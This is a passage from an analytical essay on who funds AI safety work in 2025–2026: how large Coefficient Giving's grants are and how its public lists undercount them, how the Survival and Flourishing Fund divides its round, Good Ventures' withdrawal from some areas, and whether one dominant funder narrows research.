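| The same, but other donors supply a tenth of Coefficient's money | 51% |
| The second row, without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% |

By the same method, Jaan Tallinn supplies about 2%, although he is a main funder of two of the field's best-known grant rounds. Most of the donors behind Longview and Astralis are anonymous, so it's impossible to say how many also give elsewhere.

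In July Manifund noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The public's growing interest in AI hadn't yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. Beckers launched his fund in September, but his foundation had been making grants in the field since 2023.

### Three totals for one funder

Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 could be $324 million, $351 million or $409 million.

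The first figure is the total of the 189 grants on Coefficient Giving's public list for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Manifund gets $409 million by adding 43 grants, worth $85 million, from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of those grants may have little to do with AI. The middle figure is what Coefficient Giving says it committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It is $27 million higher than the public list's total, even though that description doesn't mention governance, which the first fund also covers. The list is therefore probably missing at least $27 million in grants.

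The lists also change after the year ends. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. The first fund's list for 2025 grew from 184 grants in July to 189 in November.

The public lists for 2026 badly understate Coefficient's AI giving. They showed 88 grants worth $287 million, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. They omit the grants to Redwood Research, Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Coefficient's own figures show its AI giving almost tripling since 2025, while the lists show a 30% drop.

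Manifund describes the $1 billion as Coefficient's giving for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient's September post reports over $1 billion for AI work and counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million by that point in the year. If the post is right, the row in the table includes less non-AI money than it seems to.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that tries to combine all these lists. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026, and by 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion. Some of the increase may be new giving, but some surely comes from adding older grants. Trace includes guesses where funders publish nothing, and Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the subject labels and may get them wrong. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million in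 the database. Trace is useful for looking up a recipient, but less reliable for working out what share of the field's money goes to a particular subject.

### Technical research, governance and field-building

Coefficient's $351 million figure combines technical research, security and field-building, so how much each received is unclear from that figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is much easier to examine because the fund names every recipient. But the round was only about 6% of the year's money, and its evaluators have unusual tastes, so readers can't generalize from it to the whole field.

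*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29.4 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, or 86%, went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The author checked the recipients' websites and assigned each group one or two subjects. The AI figure is the midpoint between $28.2 million, which counts only groups that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, which also counts every group that does some AI work. The midpoint works well because few of the groups are hard to place. The author's impression is that earlier rounds spent more on other dangers, such as nuclear war.

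Dividing the AI money further is harder. The 25 largest grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, each of at least $500,000, make up two-thirds of the round. Sorted by each recipient's main work, they come out roughly as follows:

| Main work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 10 | $8.9M | 39% |
| Field-building, forecasting and public communication | 6 | $6.5M | 28% |
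| Technical AI safety research | 5 | $3.9M | 17% |
| Biosecurity, other subjects and unclear | 4 | $3.5M | 15% |

The technical share could change a lot if a few organizations were classified differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is under governance because it now mainly argues for a halt, but it began as a research institute. PIBBSS is under field-building, but it does research as well as training researchers. Moving both to the technical row raises the technical share to 29%. Palisade Research is in the technical row because it tests AI models, but many of its tests are meant to show the public and politicians what models can do. Moving only Palisade out lowers the technical share to 12%.

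Work on other catastrophic risks may become harder to fund as AI takes a larger share of the money. EA Funds says its Transformative AI Fund will for now support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI, which is a narrower scope than the Long-Term Future Fund had.

### The 68% that went to evaluations

In late 2024 a reader spent a few hours classifying the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database. About 68% of the $28 million recorded for that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. Spending on other technical safety work seemed to have fallen by about 80% since 2022. The reader worried that evaluations and benchmarks would help people recognize when dangerous AI had arrived but wouldn't help make it safe.

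The reader classified most of the grants by their names alone, with two months of the year still to go. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the drop since 2022 looked bigger than it was because some approved grants weren't yet on the website. Many of the evaluation grants also came from a single call for proposals, which also funded the Princeton benchmark. The staff member argued that, besides giving warning, good evaluations can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

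The 68% also amounts to only about $19 million, a small part of Coefficient's work. The funder now says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024.

Evaluations remained a priority in 2025. Open Philanthropy opened another call for projects to improve them, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. But its wider technical call also invited work on many other subjects. There is no complete list of what Coefficient funded afterwards, so outsiders cannot calculate a 2025 or 2026 figure comparable to the 68%.

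The largest grants Coefficient has announced in 2026 suggest a change in its research spending. Resolution, Redwood, Epoch AI and Tsimerman's institute are to receive about $308 million between them. Epoch is the only one of the four whose main work includes benchmarks, and its $68 million is 22% of the total. The share for evaluations is lower still, because Epoch also collects data and studies the economics of AI. Four large grants aren't a fair sample, but the 2024 figure may no longer describe Coefficient's research spending.

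Among the technical grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's top 25, the share of money that went to evaluations also depends on which organizations count as evaluators. The share is 14% if only METR counts, 43% if Palisade is added, and 67% if FAR.AI, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is added as well.

### Size, recipient and country

Coefficient is much less dominant by number of grants than by amount.

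| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 232 | $1.76M |
| Future of Life Institute | 8 | $885,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | 144 projects | $41,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants varied widely in size. Half were below about $240,000. The eight grants of at least $1 million made up a third of the money, while the 18 below $100,000 made up 3%.

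*Find funding fast* reports a complaint that a few large funds distribute most of the field's money privately and that small grants get the least attention. BlueDot has since made more than a thousand small grants, so they are probably less neglected now. But BlueDot gets much of its money from Coefficient, the field's main funder, so small applicants have mainly gained faster access to Coefficient's money rather than an alternative to it.

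Almost all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to nonprofits. In 2025 it recommended $582,000, under 2% of the round, directly to three universities. It also recommended $690,000, through sponsors, for research led by three named individuals, and about $1.1 million for four recipients whose legal names identify them as companies. Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research, so an academic who looked only at the Survival and Flourishing Fund would underestimate the funding available to academics.

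The share of money going abroad depends on whether grants are counted by the location of the charity that receives them or of the group they fund. Of the 25 largest grants, only one, worth $706,000 or 3% of the total, was to go to a charity outside the United States, the Czech organisation Epistea. Three British groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab, were to receive their grants through American charities. Including them raises the foreign share to 12%. Including grants from Astralis, which concentrates on Europe and Asia, would probably raise it further, but Astralis does not publish them.

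### FAR.AI's five funders

Even if one funder dominated the field, each recipient could still have several sources of income. FAR.AI is one of the better examples. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. FAR.AI says this variety helps it stay independent and survive changes in funding.

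FAR.AI doesn't say how much each funder gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 was about 3% of the roughly $30 million total, and most of it was a matching pledge. If Schmidt gave its average grant of $370,000 and the other two smaller funders gave $1 million each, the remaining $26.7 million, or 89%, would have come from Coefficient or from donors FAR.AI didn't name.

Those amounts are invented, but they show why a list of funders' names isn't enough to judge the effect of losing one. If the four smaller funders together gave $3.3 million a year, they could pay for about 14 researchers at $230,000 each. FAR.AI had 15 researchers and planned to grow to more than 30. On these assumptions, losing the largest funder would undo the expansion but probably wouldn't close the organisation.

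Other recipients, such as Resolution, depend more clearly on Coefficient. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, and a single 2025 Coefficient grant accounts for 36% of that. Outsiders can rarely calculate such shares because American charities report their total income publicly but usually don't have to name their donors. Recipients could fill this gap by publishing the percentage that comes from their largest funder.

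### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas and, by default, stop entering new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

The announcement didn't list the areas, but people familiar with them named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Open Philanthropy confirmed that its staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund that work.

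Moskovitz explained that every cause took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction. He preferred to leave such causes to donors who felt strongly about them. That preference is reasonable, but a small part of a huge budget can be most of a small field's income. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and 5% of that would be more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole round.

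By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly changed its mind. It was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and some research on humanity's long-term future.

Other funders covered some of this ground in the meantime:

- **Digital minds.** Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare, and Longview set up a private fund for digital minds, though the fund no longer has a working web page. The Transformative AI Fund will consider the subject but expects it to be a small minority of its grants.
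- **Right-of-centre policy.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.
- **The long-term future.** The same round included $103,000 for Forethought and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

These grants show that applicants had other sources of funding, though usually for much less money than Coefficient could have given. They don't prove that Good Ventures had refused the same groups.

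Regrantors can also fund projects that don't fit a large funder's programme. Manifund lists $85,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and two grants totalling $150,000 to keep Lyptus Research running until it found other funding. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million to the media company HITRECORD.

### Does one large funder narrow the field?

One argument against concentrating funding is that if Coefficient's staff underrate an approach, more than half of the field's money is unavailable to it. Researchers may then stop working on it, so fewer people remain who could show that the staff were wrong. Ten smaller funders would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

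Oliver Habryka said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had declined to support the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, two projects meant to help other donors enter the field, and had discouraged him from working on them. Another commenter thought it made sense for Jaan Tallinn to pay for both because he was the one using them. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was supposed to attract donors beyond Tallinn, and that he had asked only for money to cover development and running costs.

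Moskovitz agreed that Good Ventures' position as almost the only funder was hindering a wider mix of funding, and accepted a good deal of responsibility. He also accepted, based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, that his decisions had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

Two years later, Moskovitz was one of the first funders of Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, so public criticism evidently didn't make Habryka unfundable. But Tallinn supported him throughout, and a junior researcher with only one possible funder might reasonably be more careful.

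Defenders of a large funder can point to things that small ones couldn't do. Coefficient promised Resolution $160 million within six weeks. Ten funders giving $16 million each would have needed to agree on the plan, and each might have waited for the others. A large staff also sees most of the field's applications, so it can notice when two groups plan the same project or nobody is working on an important problem.

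Coefficient also tries to diversify internally. One team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans for the possibility that AI transforms society within a few years, while the other AI teams cover a range of timelines. This protects against some errors, but it can't protect grantees if Good Ventures changes its priorities, because all the teams draw mainly on the same fortune. After the 2024 cuts, Open Philanthropy called this dependence a structural risk.

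The case for concentrated funding is stronger for projects that need a lot of money quickly than for unusual ideas or criticism. A researcher who wants $100,000 for an unfashionable theory needs one funder who disagrees with the largest, rather than coordination among funders. The field could support both kinds of work if Coefficient kept making the big grants while other donors looked for good applicants it had rejected. Some of those donors would need evaluators who don't simply defer to Coefficient.

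### Influence or agreement

Many grantees share their funder's views about AI, but that alone doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers want to work on evaluations and 50 on theory, and a funder supports 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then 80% of funded researchers work on evaluations, though nobody has changed their plans. The list of grants might look the same if 30 of the theorists had switched to evaluations to win a grant.

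Social scientists call the first process selection and the second influence. Both narrow research, but they need different remedies. More funders with different tastes would help with selection. Countering influence also requires grants that critics can rely on, such as longer ones with no conditions on what the recipient says.

Funders sometimes influence research deliberately and publicly. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) tells applicants who are choosing between subjects to avoid those with a higher bar and ideally to pick one of the funder's favourites. Applicants who follow this advice change their plans because of the money, which may be good if the funder has chosen well.

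All 88 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants were for general support, which gives recipients more freedom in how they use the money. A recipient that wants another grant still has a reason to guess what the next panel will like.

Research can also grow without much philanthropic money. By a rough keyword count, preprints on how AI models work internally rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while grants specifically for this subject came to only about $1 million. These figures exaggerate the gap, because general grants to organisations also pay for such work. But many of the researchers get their salaries from AI companies or universities, so philanthropists' preferences matter less to these researchers.

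Detecting a funder's influence requires knowing what researchers planned before they learned what the funder wanted. An evaluator could ask applicants to record their preferred project before a call for proposals opens, then count how many propose something else. The evaluator could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners became less critical of the funder over the next two years and the others didn't, the money would be a likely cause. Anonymous surveys would also help, since a large difference between what grantees say privately and what they sign publicly would suggest that they sign out of fear rather than agreement.

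Good Ventures ruled out funding work on digital minds in 2024 and reopened the subject in 2025, which created a rough experiment. If researchers left the subject after the first decision and returned after the second, while people with other funding carried on throughout, shared belief alone would be hard to accept as the explanation. The comparison would have to account for AI models becoming more lifelike over the same period, which could have drawn people to the subject whoever funded the work.
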